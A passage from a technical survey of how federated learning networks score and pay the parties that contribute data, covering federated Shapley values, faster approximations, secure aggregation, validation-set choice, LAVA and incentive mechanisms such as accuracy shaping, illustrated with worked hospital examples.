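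In the first task, 20 parties had wrong labels on 10% of their MNIST images, or 3% of their CIFAR-10 images. The server looked for the mislabeled images by inspecting the parties with the lowest scores first. The federated Shapley value and a round-by-round leave-one-out score worked about equally well when all parties held similar data, but the Shapley value did better when the data differed. Wang and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out does worse because it compares only the full group with the group minus one party, and models trained on just a few digits are poor in any case.

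In the second task, an attacker controlled 30% of the parties and trained their models to misclassify images containing a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. This backdoor attack leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary images high. The Shapley value again identified the attacker's parties better than leave-one-out did. But the score measures only accuracy on ordinary images, so an attacker whose updates improve that accuracy could still score well.

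The first of the federated value's two failures is that early rounds count too much. A model improves fastest at first, and each round's scores add up to that round's gain, so parties selected early receive most of the total. Wang and colleagues tried dividing each round's scores by their overall size before adding them across rounds. This made it much easier to separate the parties with wrong labels from the rest, but the scores no longer add up to the model's utility, and they lose additivity. That may be acceptable for finding bad data, but dividing money requires rescaling the scores.

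The second failure appeared when they retrained, dropping the lowest-scoring of the selected parties in each round. On MNIST, with data that differed between parties, leave-one-out gave better models when only a few parties were dropped. Parties that the server had selected throughout training tended to score higher, and those it had rarely selected were more likely to have negative scores. When 10 of 100 parties are selected at random in each of 25 rounds, about 7 on average are never selected, and they score exactly zero however good their data are.

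### Repairing the scores of unselected parties

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, measured how much the scores of two parties with identical data can differ by chance. They gave one of ten parties an exact copy of another's MNIST images, trained for 10 rounds with 3 parties selected in each, and repeated this 50 times. In 65% of the runs, the lower of the two scores was less than half the higher one. The two scores are equal on average over many runs, but a network trains its model only once and pays its parties based on that run.

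They fix this by estimating what the unselected parties would have contributed. The estimate can be pictured as filling in a table with a row for each round and a column for every coalition, where each entry is the fall in the model's error if the server had averaged only that coalition's updates. With ten parties, the table has 1,023 columns, not counting the empty coalition. In a round where the server selects three parties, it can compute only seven of that row's entries.

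The missing entries are predictable if the table has a simple structure. Parties with similar data produce similar columns, and consecutive rounds produce similar rows. Suppose all three hospitals take part in round 1, where A, B and C would alone achieve gains of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06. In round 2 the server selects only C, whose gain is 0.03. If every coalition's gain shrinks in the same proportion, A and B would have achieved 0.06 each. Fan and colleagues use a more flexible version of this idea, which recommender systems use to predict how a viewer would rate a film. Each round t gets a short list of numbers wₜ, each coalition S gets a list h_S, and the predicted entry is the sum of the products of matching numbers. A program chooses the lists to minimise

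Σ (Uₜ(S) − wₜ · h_S)² + λ · (sum of squares of all the numbers in the lists)

where the first sum covers only the entries that the server observed, and the second term keeps the numbers small so that the lists don't fit noise. The completed federated Shapley value then applies the ordinary formula to all the parties in every round, selected or not.

If the filled-in table is exact, identical parties get identical scores. If its errors add up to at most δ in each column, the scores of two identical parties among N differ by at most 4δ/N. Fan and colleagues prove that the table has the required structure for some simple models, including certain forms of logistic regression. For neural networks, they rely on experiments, in which a few patterns accounted for most of the table. On all four datasets, two parties with the same data got more similar scores than under the original method. Scores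 from the filled-in table also ranked ten parties by the amount of noise in their data almost as well as scores from the complete table.

The method needs at least one round in which every party takes part, since the server can't estimate the value of a party's data until that data has been used. With 3 of 10 parties per round, this uses about as much communication as four ordinary rounds. The server also runs more tests, and when it selects 30% of the parties, the repaired scores take roughly three times as long to compute as the originals.

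Whether identical data should earn identical scores depends on what the payment is for. With the repair, B earns money for what its records could have done in rounds it sat out. A network that pays for work done might prefer to pay A instead, because A did the computing.

### Cutting the cost

Testing combinations of parties can take far longer than training. In *Ripple Shapley*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds. Training alone took 481 seconds on average, while training and computing the federated Shapley value took 48,283 seconds, more than 13 hours. Newer methods save time in different ways, and some no longer estimate the same quantity.

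#### Retraining on a few small coalitions

Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*, go back to the ordinary Shapley value and retrain, but only on a few coalitions. Their method, IPSS, rests on the observation that a new party usually adds little once several others have joined, so small coalitions account for most of the score. With ten parties and a budget of 32 models, it works as follows:

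1. Test the untrained model and train one model on each party's data alone. This uses 11 of the 32.
2. Check whether the budget covers every coalition of the next size. There are 45 pairs and only 21 models left, so it does not.
3. Choose pairs at random so that every party appears equally often. Twenty pairs put each party in four of them.
4. Train and test a model for each chosen pair.
5. Put the measured utilities into the ordinary Shapley formula and leave out every term that contains an unmeasured one.

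Wei and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters split by writer (the FEMNIST dataset) and on census records split by occupation (Adult). They compared its scores with exact ones from retraining on every coalition. The error is the length of the vector of differences divided by the length of the vector of exact scores. Giving every party zero would therefore have an error of exactly 1. With ten parties and a small neural network, they found:

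| Method | FEMNIST: seconds | FEMNIST: error | Adult: seconds | Adult: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 95,985 | 0 | 28,983 | 0 |
| IPSS | 568 | 0.02 | 206 | 0.08 |
| CC-Shapley | 5,988 | 1.16 | 1,850 | 0.09 |
| GTG-Shapley | 1,086 | 0.85 | 1,428 | 3.95 |
| λ-MR | 3,764 | 0.83 | 5,575 | 3.83 |
| OR | 1,414 | 3.09 | 1,127 | 0.99 |

CC-Shapley also retrains on sampled coalitions, comparing each with the parties outside it. The last three methods rebuild the coalitions' models without retraining, using the updates that parties sent during the main run. GTG-Shapley and λ-MR do this round by round, as the federated Shapley value does. Their large errors suggest that round-by-round scores are a poor substitute for the ordinary Shapley value, at least in absolute size. The methods could have disagreed much less about the parties' ranking, but Wei and colleagues do not report this.

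IPSS did well partly because the tests suited it. With six parties, its budget of eight models covered the untrained model, each party alone and at most one pair, so a party's score was essentially the gain from training on its data alone, divided by six. For one type of neural network, the error against the exact scores was only 0.02, which means that almost any one party's data were enough to train a good model. For the other type, the error was 0.49. The mathematical guarantee covers only linear regression when all parties hold equal amounts of data from the same population, a case in which every party has the same expected score anyway.

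The three hospitals show that the method can underrate a party that fills a gap. In the example where A and B hold the same records and the three together reach 0.36, a budget of seven utility evaluations covers the untrained model, each hospital alone and all three pairs. Only the utility of all three together is missing, so the method omits what each hospital adds when it joins last. A and B add nothing at that point, so each still scores 0.11. C adds 0.16, and without that term its score falls from 0.14 to (0.10 + 0.16)/3 = 0.087. C drops from first place to last, although the missing utility is that of the model the hospitals had already trained.

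#### Scoring groups of similar parties

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, reduce the number of players instead. The server compresses each party's update to 1,024 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between updates. It then groups the N parties into about √N clusters with similar updates and estimates each cluster's Shapley value from 50 random orders. It divides each cluster's score among the members according to how closely each member's update points in the direction that would reduce the error on the server's validation set.

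On CIFAR-10 with 16 parties, the method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.985 with the exact values from all 65,536 coalitions, where 1 means the same ranking. Scoring took 0.5 seconds, against 18,500 for the exact values. On chest X-rays split among 100 simulated hospitals, scoring took 14 seconds, against more than five hours for 10,000 random orders, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.965.

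Clustering handles copies well if A and B are in the same cluster, because they then share one score. But the division within a cluster uses an exponential function and is not a Shapley value. At the setting Cheng and colleagues chose, a gap of 0.25 in alignment multiplies a party's share by about 148. They intend this to reward parties with rare and useful data, but the Shapley conditions do not require it.

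#### Comparing updates with a reference step

Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, change the utility function. In each round the server trains briefly on its own validation data, starting from the same model as the parties. A coalition's utility is then high if its average update is close to the server's:

v(S) = 1 / (1 + d²/r²)

where d is the distance between the two updates and r is the length of the server's. Suppose the model has one parameter and the server's step raises it by 1.0, while A raises it by 0.6 and C by 2.0. Doing nothing has a utility of 0.50, and so does C's update alone, because each misses by 1.0. A's has 0.86, and their average, 1.3, has 0.92. A therefore scores 0.39 and C scores 0.03.

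Kuznetsov and Wang tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 parties, 10 per round, 20 random orders per round and 500 validation examples on the server. They used the accumulated scores as weights for averaging the updates. When 20 parties had systematically wrong labels, all 20 ended with a weight of zero, and the final model was more accurate than with plain averaging, leave-one-out or a method based on the direction of updates. However, many honest parties with an unusual mix of images also ended with a weight of zero. For a hospital with rare patients, the score would depend on whether the server's validation data include similar patients. Kuznetsov and Wang did not compare the scores with exact Shapley values.

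#### Following an update into later rounds

An update made in round 1 still affects the model in round 10, an effect that all the round-by-round scores leave out. Ripple Shapley, by Zeng and colleagues, accounts for it by giving each record two scores. The "drop" is the record's immediate effect on the validation error during the party's own training. The "ripple" is its estimated effect on the next rounds, which depends on how far later training undoes or preserves the change. For a model with one parameter, each round multiplies an earlier change by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h measures how sharply the error curve bends. With η = 0.1 and h = 2, a change of 1.0 shrinks to 0.8 after one round, 0.64 after two and about 0.01 after twenty. Real models have a large matrix in place of h, and the method keeps only its most important directions. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, most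 ripples had settled after about 20 rounds.

Training with these scores took 985 seconds for 100 rounds, about twice as long as training without them and a forty-ninth as long as the federated Shapley value took. Zeng and colleagues don't report how far the scores are from exact ones, because they think that comparison is a poor guide to practical usefulness. They show that when some of the data were corrupt, weighting parties by the scores gave models about as accurate as those from rival methods, or more accurate.

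This leaves open whether the scores are fair enough to use for payments. The drop term evaluates each record's step separately, so if A and B join the same round with the same records, both get full credit. Cheng and colleagues raise this objection against first-order scores in general, which treat the value of two parties together as the sum of their separate values. Ripple Shapley also gives early joiners more credit than late joiners with identical data. Zeng and colleagues defend this as a first-mover advantage, whereas Fan and colleagues aim for the opposite.

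### Scores that change with the averaging rule

The server can use an aggregation rule other than a plain average of the updates, such as one that adds momentum from earlier rounds, adapts the step size, uses the median or discards updates far from the rest. The parties' data are the same under every rule, so each party's score should be similar too.

Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, tested how the aggregation rule affects each party's share of the reward. They trained models more than 20,000 times using eight rules and four image datasets, with three or five parties. They computed Shapley values in every round and converted the totals to percentage shares. With three parties, switching rules could change a party's share by as much as half of the total reward. Shares under plain averaging differed from those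 under other rules by up to 30%. A party that knows this has a reason to argue for the rule that gives it the largest share.

They also compared the shares with the sizes of the parties' datasets, which they treated as the correct shares. This is defensible only because they drew every party's images from the same collection, so the parties differed mainly in how many images they had. Most rules came much closer to the correct shares than an equal split did when sizes were very unequal, but an equal split beat every rule when sizes were nearly equal. With three parties of nearly equal size on CIFAR-10 and plain averaging, the worst-scored party's share was off by about six percentage points on average, which is more than €2,000 on a sale of €36,000.

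The same group proposed a remedy in *FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026). In each round, the server picks one of five aggregation rules at random. The method repeats the whole training 30 times and averages the resulting shares. They compared this with running eight rules once each and averaging the shares. The standard deviation of a party's share was at least four times smaller across the FedRandom runs than across the eight rules. Since the runs differed so little, most of the earlier instability probably came from lasting differences between rules, which mixing the rules evens out.

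The remedy mainly makes the scores more consistent. It does much less to bring the average shares closer to the size-based answer. Geimer and colleagues report that this gap shrinks by more than a third in half of all scenarios, but in their table of averages that happens in only 3 of 36 settings, and the median reduction is about 11%. The remedy also needs 30 extra training runs, which is hard to justify for a small network. Exact ordinary Shapley values take only 7 runs for three hospitals and 31 for five, and the runs for smaller coalitions involve fewer hospitals.

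### When the server sees only the sum

All the round-by-round methods above need each party's separate update, which can reveal something about its records. Secure aggregation is a way for the server to learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to send 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of the two adds and the other subtracts:

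- A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 3.
- A sends 0.80 + 5 + 2 = 7.80.
- B sends 0.40 − 5 + 3 = −1.60.
- C sends 0.30 − 2 − 3 = −4.70.

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum, 1.50, but it cannot work out a hospital's own update from that hospital's message. In practice the hospitals draw these secret numbers from a very large range, so the messages look like pure noise.

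The server can then average all the updates, but it can't test the average of A and C alone, so it can't compute the federated Shapley value. Asking for a separate masked sum for each coalition would reveal the individual updates that masking is meant to hide. The sum for A alone is A's update, and so is the sum for all three hospitals minus the sum for B and C. The three pairwise sums alone are enough to recover every update.

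Compressing the updates does not solve this. Cheng and colleagues found that their random projection made training images much harder to reconstruct, but the server computes the projection from the full update, so it protects only against someone who sees only the compressed version. In Ripple Shapley, parties send the server more than they would in ordinary training, including scores for individual records and a summary of how their error curves bend.

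One solution is to compute the scores under encryption. Wei and colleagues mention a scheme by Zheng and co-authors that uses two servers. In a typical scheme of this kind, each hospital splits its update into two random-looking parts, for instance 0.80 into 3.10 and −2.30, and sends one to each server. The servers can compute with these parts without seeing the update, provided they don't share them with each other. Addition takes little computation, but testing a neural network this way takes many more steps than testing it without encryption, and a Shapley value requires many tests.

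Scoring groups of parties takes less computation than scoring each party. The server splits the parties into random groups, uses secure aggregation to sum the updates within each group, and computes the groups' Shapley values from those sums. Each member gets an equal share of its group's score, and the server draws new groups in the next round. Over many rounds, parties with better data tend to get higher scores, but these scores are noisier than ones computed for each party individually. The method needs enough parties to form several groups of three or more, so it suits 100 clinics better than three hospitals. Late in training, a party's updates may change little from round to round, and a server could then estimate them by comparing the sums of many different groups.

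The parties can also calculate leave-one-out scores themselves. Each hospital knows its own update and the total, so it can subtract its update and test the resulting model. The server never sees the individual updates, but it has to trust each hospital to report its result honestly, even though the hospital is paid according to what it reports.

Retraining fits secure aggregation better, since each coalition trains a separate model and the server needs only the combined updates in each round. The coalition must have at least two parties, and three or more is safer, because in a pair each party can subtract its own update from the total and see the other's. IPSS is fast because it trains on single parties and pairs, which secure aggregation protects least.

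## Scores measured against a known ground truth

The server usually tests each coalition's model on a validation set, whether it retrains the coalitions or only recombines their updates. If the parties accept a known accuracy curve instead, the server does not have to test any models. Whoever picks the validation examples or the curve has a large influence on the scores.

### How large a validation set must be

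A small validation set can be enough to find bad data. Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019), in *Data Valuation Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to give each training record a probability, which serves as its score. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out choices and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Here, each step works as follows:

1. The network assigns a probability to every record in a batch, and the program picks records at random according to these probabilities.
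2. A predictor trains on the picked records only.
3. The program measures the predictor's error on the validation set and compares it with the average error over recent steps.
4. If the error is lower than that average, the network makes similar picks more likely. If it is higher, the network makes them less likely.

Yoon and colleagues gave 20% of the training records random labels and tested how many validation examples the method needed to find the mislabelled records. On three datasets, 100 to 400 examples gave reasonable results, and on one of these, a set of census records, even 10 were enough. A validation set can be large enough to find mislabelled records even when it is far too small to train on. In another experiment, 40% of the labels in a set of 50,000 photographs were wrong and the validation set had 1,000 images. A model trained on the validation set alone was 10% accurate,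 one trained on all the noisy data was 51% accurate, and one trained with the learned scores was 67% accurate.

Payments need more precision than this. Suppose we train one model with hospital C's data and one without. Including the data raises accuracy by one percentage point, and exactly one of the two models is right for 4% of patients. With 400 validation patients, the standard error of the measured gain is about √(0.04/400) = 0.01, as large as the gain. With 10,000 patients, it is 0.002. Averaging many such gains into a Shapley value doesn't remove the error, because the server measures all of them on the same patients.

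### Who chooses it

The make-up of the validation set matters as much as its size. In the earlier example, A's and B's records each cover the common form of a disease, and only C's records cover the rarer form. If a share q of the validation patients has the common form, the Shapley values are q/2 each for A and B and 1 − q for C. C's share of a €36,000 payment is then €10,800 if 70% of the validation patients have the common form and €18,000 if 50% do, even though no hospital's data have changed. Each hospital therefore has a reason to argue for a validation set that resembles its own patients.

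*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) gives the example of two private hospitals that pool their data to predict diabetes. The hospitals differ in the size and quality of their data and in the patients they want predictions for, so the coordinator cannot easily decide which patients belong in the validation set. The paper calls reaching agreement on this "often a tedious or even impossible process", especially when the patients change over time. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same problem for competing healthcare firms. Both papers score data without a validation set.

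The method of Yoon and colleagues also requires validation examples from the population where the parties will use the model. In one experiment, the researchers forecast sales for one type of shop using records from three other types, with 1% of all the data as the validation set. For one shop type, selecting the records that suited the validation set cut the typical error from 77% to 36%. If the parties had wanted forecasts for another type of shop, other records would have scored highly.

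Even noise in the validation set can change the scores. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the validation inputs, as a hospital might do to protect patients' privacy, and recomputed Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The training records' scores moved towards zero, and fewer were positive. They trace this to two effects. When a validation patient is close to the boundary between two diagnoses, a little noise changes which training records are nearest, and the scores from that patient shrink. When the patient is far from the boundary, the diagnosis stays the same, but fewer records get a positive score. Part of the overall fall probably follows from efficiency, the property that scores add up to the model's utility, because models tend to do worse on distorted inputs.

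Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the scores separately for patients near the boundary and far from it. On six real datasets, it restores the spread of the scores and the share that are positive. But the correction takes both targets from the scores on the noise-free validation set, and anyone who has that set can use it directly instead of correcting the scores.

### LAVA: distance instead of accuracy

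*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the validation set but does not train any models on the data it scores. It measures how far the training data are from the validation set and scores each record by its effect on this distance. This lets the parties value data before anyone has chosen a model to train.

The measure is a Wasserstein distance. Each dataset has a total weight of 1, spread evenly over its records. Moving weight from a training record to a validation record costs the amount moved times the distance between the two records, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of turning one dataset into the other. In LAVA, the distance between two records is

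distance between their features + c · distance between their labels

where c is a chosen weight. The distance between two labels is itself a Wasserstein distance, measured between the features of all training records with the first label and all validation records with the second. This is why the method can find wrong labels. If a healthy patient's record carries the label "cancer", it is far from the healthy validation patients because of its label and far from those with cancer because of its features.

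Just and colleagues prove that a model's loss on the validation set is at most

training loss + kε · W + a remainder

where W is the distance, ε limits how sharply the model's predictions can change with the input, and k limits how sharply the loss can change with the prediction. The remainder is small if similar patients usually have the same label in both datasets. This is an upper limit, so a large distance does not prove that the model will be poor.

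Suppose all patients have the same diagnosis and the only feature is one laboratory value. Three training records have the values 1, 2 and 9, and four validation patients have 1, 2, 3 and 4. The distance between the two datasets is the smallest average amount by which the values must move to turn the first into the second. Here it is 2.0, of which the record at 9 accounts for 1.75. If 1% of the total weight moves to that record, in equal parts from the other two, the distance rises to 2.045, a rate of 4.5 per unit of weight. The rates for the records at 1 and 2 are −1.5 and −3. A record's score is its rate with the sign reversed, so the scores are 1.5, 3 and −4.5.

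The algorithm that finds the distance also produces these rates, so scoring every record takes almost no extra computation. The scores can be used to rank records, but they always add up to zero, so dividing a payment with them requires a further rule.

Just and colleagues tested LAVA on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, with 10,000 more for validation. They trained one network on the validation images to turn each picture into features. When they corrupted a quarter of the training images with strong noise, all 12,500 were among the 15,000 lowest LAVA scores. Wrong labels were harder to find. When they shuffled a quarter of the labels and used only 2,000 validation images, the lowest-scoring half of the data contained 80% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for a random half. The best competing method needed 10,000 validation images to do as well. LAVA is better at spotting images that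 look very different from the rest. When deer were hidden among trucks, about 94% of the first 500 images it flagged were deer, but when cats were hidden among dogs, only about 46% were cats.

Just and colleagues point out that an attacker could design harmful data that lies close to the validation set, and that the distance does not account for goals other than accuracy, such as equal treatment of patient groups. Their version also compares the features of all records in one place, which hospitals in a federated network may not allow.

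### Accuracy as a known function of the number of records

If the parties know how accuracy grows with the number of records, the server only needs to count each party's records. Karimireddy and colleagues use this assumption to study how much data parties will collect. Their example is a government that requires makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data. Collecting these data is expensive because someone has to drive, so a company that expects to get its competitors' data for free may collect less.

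Each party i has the utility

uᵢ = accuracy of the model it receives − cᵢ · mᵢ

where mᵢ is the number of records it collects and cᵢ is the cost of one record, expressed in units of accuracy. If c = 0.000001, one percentage point of accuracy is worth the cost of 10,000 records. For the accuracy of a model trained on m records, they use

a(m) = a_opt − 2√(k/m)

or zero if this is negative. Here a_opt is the best accuracy the type of model can reach, and k measures how hard the task is. The formula simplifies a statistical guarantee that accuracy will, with 99% probability, be at least a certain amount. It is therefore a cautious estimate, not a curve measured on a real task.

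Take a_opt = 0.95, k = 1 and c = 0.000001. One more record raises accuracy by about √k · m^(−3/2), which falls as m grows. A party working alone stops when this gain equals the cost of a record:

m* = k^(1/3) / c^(2/3) = 10,000

Its accuracy is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, its costs are 0.01 and its utility is 0.92.

In general, the best utility a party can reach alone is a_opt − 3(kc)^(1/3). This is positive only if

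c < a_opt³ / (27k)

which is about 0.032 here. Karimireddy and colleagues print a_opt³ / (3k), a threshold nine times higher, and this appears to be a mistake. With c = 0.1, their version would make the task worthwhile, but the party would collect about 5 records at a cost of 0.46 and reach an accuracy of only 0.02. A party above the correct threshold collects nothing.

### Why plain sharing leaves one party collecting data

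In ordinary federated learning, every party gets the full model. If the other parties have already contributed records, a party's next record adds less accuracy than it would if the party worked alone. The party therefore collects only enough to bring the total up to its own m*.

The party with the lowest cost per record has the largest m*. When the total number of records reaches that m*, another record is worth exactly what it costs that party and less than it costs the others. The cheapest party therefore has no reason to collect more, and the others have no reason to collect any. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own contribution.

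For example, suppose hospital A pays 0.000001 per record and hospital B pays eight times as much. Alone, A collects 10,000 records and B collects 2,500, which gives B an accuracy of 0.91 and a utility of 0.89. When they share, A still collects 10,000 and B collects none. B's utility rises to 0.93 and A's stays at 0.92, so all the gain from sharing goes to B, which contributes no records.

Ten parties with the same cost collect 10,000 records in total, however they divide them. If they collect 1,000 each, the model has an accuracy of 0.93, no better than one party's model, and each party's utility is 0.929.

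Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a task too costly for any single party will also remain unsolved under plain sharing. Their argument works if one party has a strictly lower cost than the rest, because the others then collect nothing and rely on that party's data. It does not rule out collaboration between parties with equal costs. With k = 10,000 and a cost per record of c = 0.000004, no party would start alone, but ten equal parties could settle on about 8,550 records each. The accuracy would be only 0.27, but each party would have a utility of 0.23 and lose slightly by stopping.

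### Accuracy shaping

To make parties collect more, the server can tie the accuracy each party receives to the number of records it contributes. Karimireddy and colleagues call this accuracy shaping. Party i receives a model with accuracy

- a(mᵢ), if it contributes no more than the m* it would collect alone
- a(m*) + (cᵢ + ε)(mᵢ − m*), if it contributes between m* and a higher number, m_max
- a(all parties' records), if it contributes m_max or more

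where ε is a tiny positive number. In the middle range, each extra record raises the party's accuracy by slightly more than it costs, so the party keeps going until it reaches m_max. At that point the middle formula gives the accuracy of the full model, and the server has nothing more to offer.

With ten equal parties, m_max is the solution of

0.93 + 0.000001 · (m − 10,000) = 0.95 − 2/√(10m)

which is about 26,100 records. Together the parties collect about 261,000 records instead of 10,000, and the model's accuracy is 0.946. Every party gets this full model, so in equilibrium the server never has to hand out a worse one.

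Each party's costs are now 0.026, which leaves it with a utility of 0.92, the same as it had alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other rule can collect more data without making some party worse off than if it had worked alone. In this example, a party can always get 0.92 by itself, and no model is more accurate than 0.95, so the party will never accept costs above 0.03, which corresponds to 30,000 records. Each party gets closer to this limit as more parties take part.

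The parties are therefore worse off than when each contributed 1,000 records and freely shared the result. Karimireddy and colleagues accept this because they aim to collect as much data as possible, and the benefit goes to the people who use the model, such as passengers or patients. A network run for the hospitals' own benefit might prefer a different rule.

Accuracy shaping can also make it feasible for parties to take on tasks that none would attempt alone. In the example with k = 10,000 and c = 0.000004, ten parties can each collect about 202,000 records and reach an accuracy of 0.81, though the costs use up the whole benefit. Collecting nothing is also an equilibrium, because no party has a reason to start if nobody else contributes. The server can prevent this by committing to contribute some data itself.

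### What the scheme assumes

These results depend on four assumptions:

- **Identical distributions:** all parties draw their records from the same population.
- **Interchangeable records:** to a given party, every record has the same value and the same cost.
- **A known curve:** the server knows a(m) before anyone collects data.
- **Verifiable costs:** a party cannot claim a false cost per record.

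The parties also hand over their raw records, and the server doesn't check whether these are genuine.

A party could gain by lying about its costs. Suppose one of the ten parties claims a cost of 0.000008, eight times the true figure. The server would then calculate that the party would collect only 2,500 records alone, and would give it eight times the reward for each further record. The party would get the full model by contributing about 7,000 records, and its utility would rise from 0.92 to 0.939.

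Karimireddy and colleagues consider a simple case where each party's cost is either low or high and the server knows only the probabilities. In their solution, the server gives parties that contribute at the high-cost level a somewhat worse model than the full one, which makes it unattractive for a low-cost party to pretend its cost is high. The server collects less data than it would if it knew the costs, and low-cost parties may keep some extra utility.

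### What later work relaxes

*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) extends accuracy shaping in a scheme called RealFM. The parties keep their raw records and send only model updates. Each party has its own accuracy curve, and the server can pay money as well as improve the model. The value of accuracy can also be nonlinear. In one example, an accuracy of a is worth 1/(1 − a)² − 1, so going from 98% to 99% is worth about 50,000 times as much as going from 48% to 49%.

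RealFM still needs known curves, and the parties must tell the server their costs and how much they value accuracy. The parties' curves can level off at different heights, but otherwise only the total number of records counts. RealFM also assumes that the joint model is at least as accurate as any party's own model. Bornstein and colleagues say this assumption may fail when one party's data differ greatly from the rest.

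In tests with 16 parties on two image datasets, the server's utility was up to five orders of magnitude higher than under a federated version of the original scheme. Much of this difference seems to come from how utility is measured. At 95% accuracy, the new formula gives 399, while the original scheme gives 0.95.

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, drop the assumption that records are interchangeable. They trained models on a fixed total number of handwritten characters from two parties, and the first party's error fell steadily as its share of the records grew. In their theory, each party contributes as little data as it can while keeping its error on its own patients below a limit with a certain probability.

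Suppose 90% of one hospital's patients have type 1 of a disease and 10% have type 2, while another hospital has the reverse. Each needs at least an 81% chance that its model has seen both types. One record from each hospital is enough, but if the second contributes nothing, the first needs 16 records. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither hospital can cut its own contribution alone and still reach 81%. Procaccia and colleagues also construct cases where even the best equilibrium takes more records than full cooperation, by a factor with no upper limit, and cases where no stable set of fixed contributions exists.

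In one proposal, a coordinator decides how many records each party collects and pays each party exactly its costs. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally intractable in general, but an efficient method finds a plan that costs at most a logarithmic factor more. The parties then have no reason to misreport what their data look like. Because the parties only receive money, someone outside the group has to provide it.

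Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, use money that moves between the parties. Each party's payment is its Shapley value minus the value of the model it receives:

pᵢ = φᵢ − aᵢ

The Shapley value here divides the model's total value to all parties among them, so the payments add up to zero. A party's utility is then its Shapley value minus its costs. The payments do not include those costs, so the server only needs to know how valuable the model would be to each party for any combination of contributions.

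*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows that this rule makes parties collect too much data. The Shapley value includes orders in which a party joins first, when its records add far more accuracy than they do to the full group. The rule therefore rewards the party for an extra record as if the group were smaller than it is.

They compare it with an older economic rule that reimburses each party's costs and charges it a price for all the data it benefits from. This rule leads to the contributions that maximise the parties' total utility. It works only if at least three parties benefit from each party's data. Applied to the ten equal parties and the accuracy curve above, the rules compare as follows:

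| Rule | Records per party | Accuracy | Utility per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.920 |
| Plain sharing, split evenly | 1,000 | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Charging for benefits | 4,600 | 0.941 | 0.936 |
| Shapley payments | 15,800 | 0.945 | 0.929 |
| Accuracy shaping | 26,100 | 0.946 | 0.920 |

When the parties are identical, no money changes hands under either payment rule, because each party owes as much as it is owed. The parties contribute because they would have to pay if they did not.

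When parties' data differ, Shapley payments can leave a party worse off than if it had worked alone. Suppose hospitals D and E each hold 10,000 records. E's records help both hospitals equally, but D's records help only D. The joint model has an accuracy of 0.936 for D and 0.93 for E. If D joins first, it adds 0.93, but if it joins after E, it adds only 0.006, because E's records alone give D an accuracy of 0.93. D's Shapley value is therefore the average, 0.468, and D has to pay E the other half of its model's value. After costs, D has a utility of 0.458, compared with 0.92 if it had worked alone.

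Alkarmi and colleagues prove that charging for benefits avoids this as long as no party's data harm another party, but some parties then receive less than their Shapley value. A network could also keep the Shapley payments and compensate parties like D in advance, if someone provides the money.

They also tested both payment rules in real training, with three parties that each held 400 images of handwritten digits, spread evenly over the ten digits. At a cost of 0.01 per image, some parties would have done better alone under the Shapley payments, which their theory rules out for identical parties. One possible reason is that measured accuracy fluctuates, whereas all the schemes in the table assume that it follows a smooth curve.

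## Scores without reference data, and parties who copy or invent data

For hospitals that cannot agree on a validation set or an accuracy curve, researchers have tried scoring each party's data by how varied the records are, how much they change beliefs about the model, how close they are to everyone's combined data, or how often the party's reports match the others'. Each method relies on an assumption that is hard to check without the missing reference. Some methods also reward parties for copying or inventing records.

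### How varied the records are

Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, measure variety by volume. If X is a table with one row per record and one column per feature, its volume is

Vol(X) = √det(XᵀX)

where det is the determinant. With two records and two features, this is the area of the parallelogram that the records span. The records (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a volume of 1, while (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) have a volume of only 0.2 because they are nearly the same. The volume of a coalition's combined records then serves as its utility in the Shapley formula.

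Xu and colleagues prove that data with more volume gives better predictions when there is a single feature. Suppose two parties each fit a line through the origin. The slope fitted to their combined data is an average of their two slopes, weighted by the squares of the volumes, so the party with the larger volume has a slope closer to the combined one. The proof therefore compares each party's slope with the one fitted to the combined data, and that data may be wrong.

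With more features, the dataset with the larger volume can predict worse for some outcomes. In simulations with up to ten features, the larger volume gave the smaller error in more than half of the trials, but this is a weak standard because picking a dataset at random would succeed about half the time.

Volume also ignores labels. A hospital that got every diagnosis wrong scores as high as one that got them all right, if their other data are the same. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the method's poor results on many tasks to this. Extreme values can also inflate the volume. Adding the record (3, 3) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises it from 1 to 4.4, whether the record describes an unusual patient, contains a typing error or was invented. Xu and colleagues exclude outliers from their analysis.

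### How much the records change beliefs

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the parties believe about the model's parameters θ before they see any data. The data turn the prior into a posterior. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* scores a coalition C by the "surprise" in its data:

v(C) = KL( p(θ | data of C) ‖ p(θ) )

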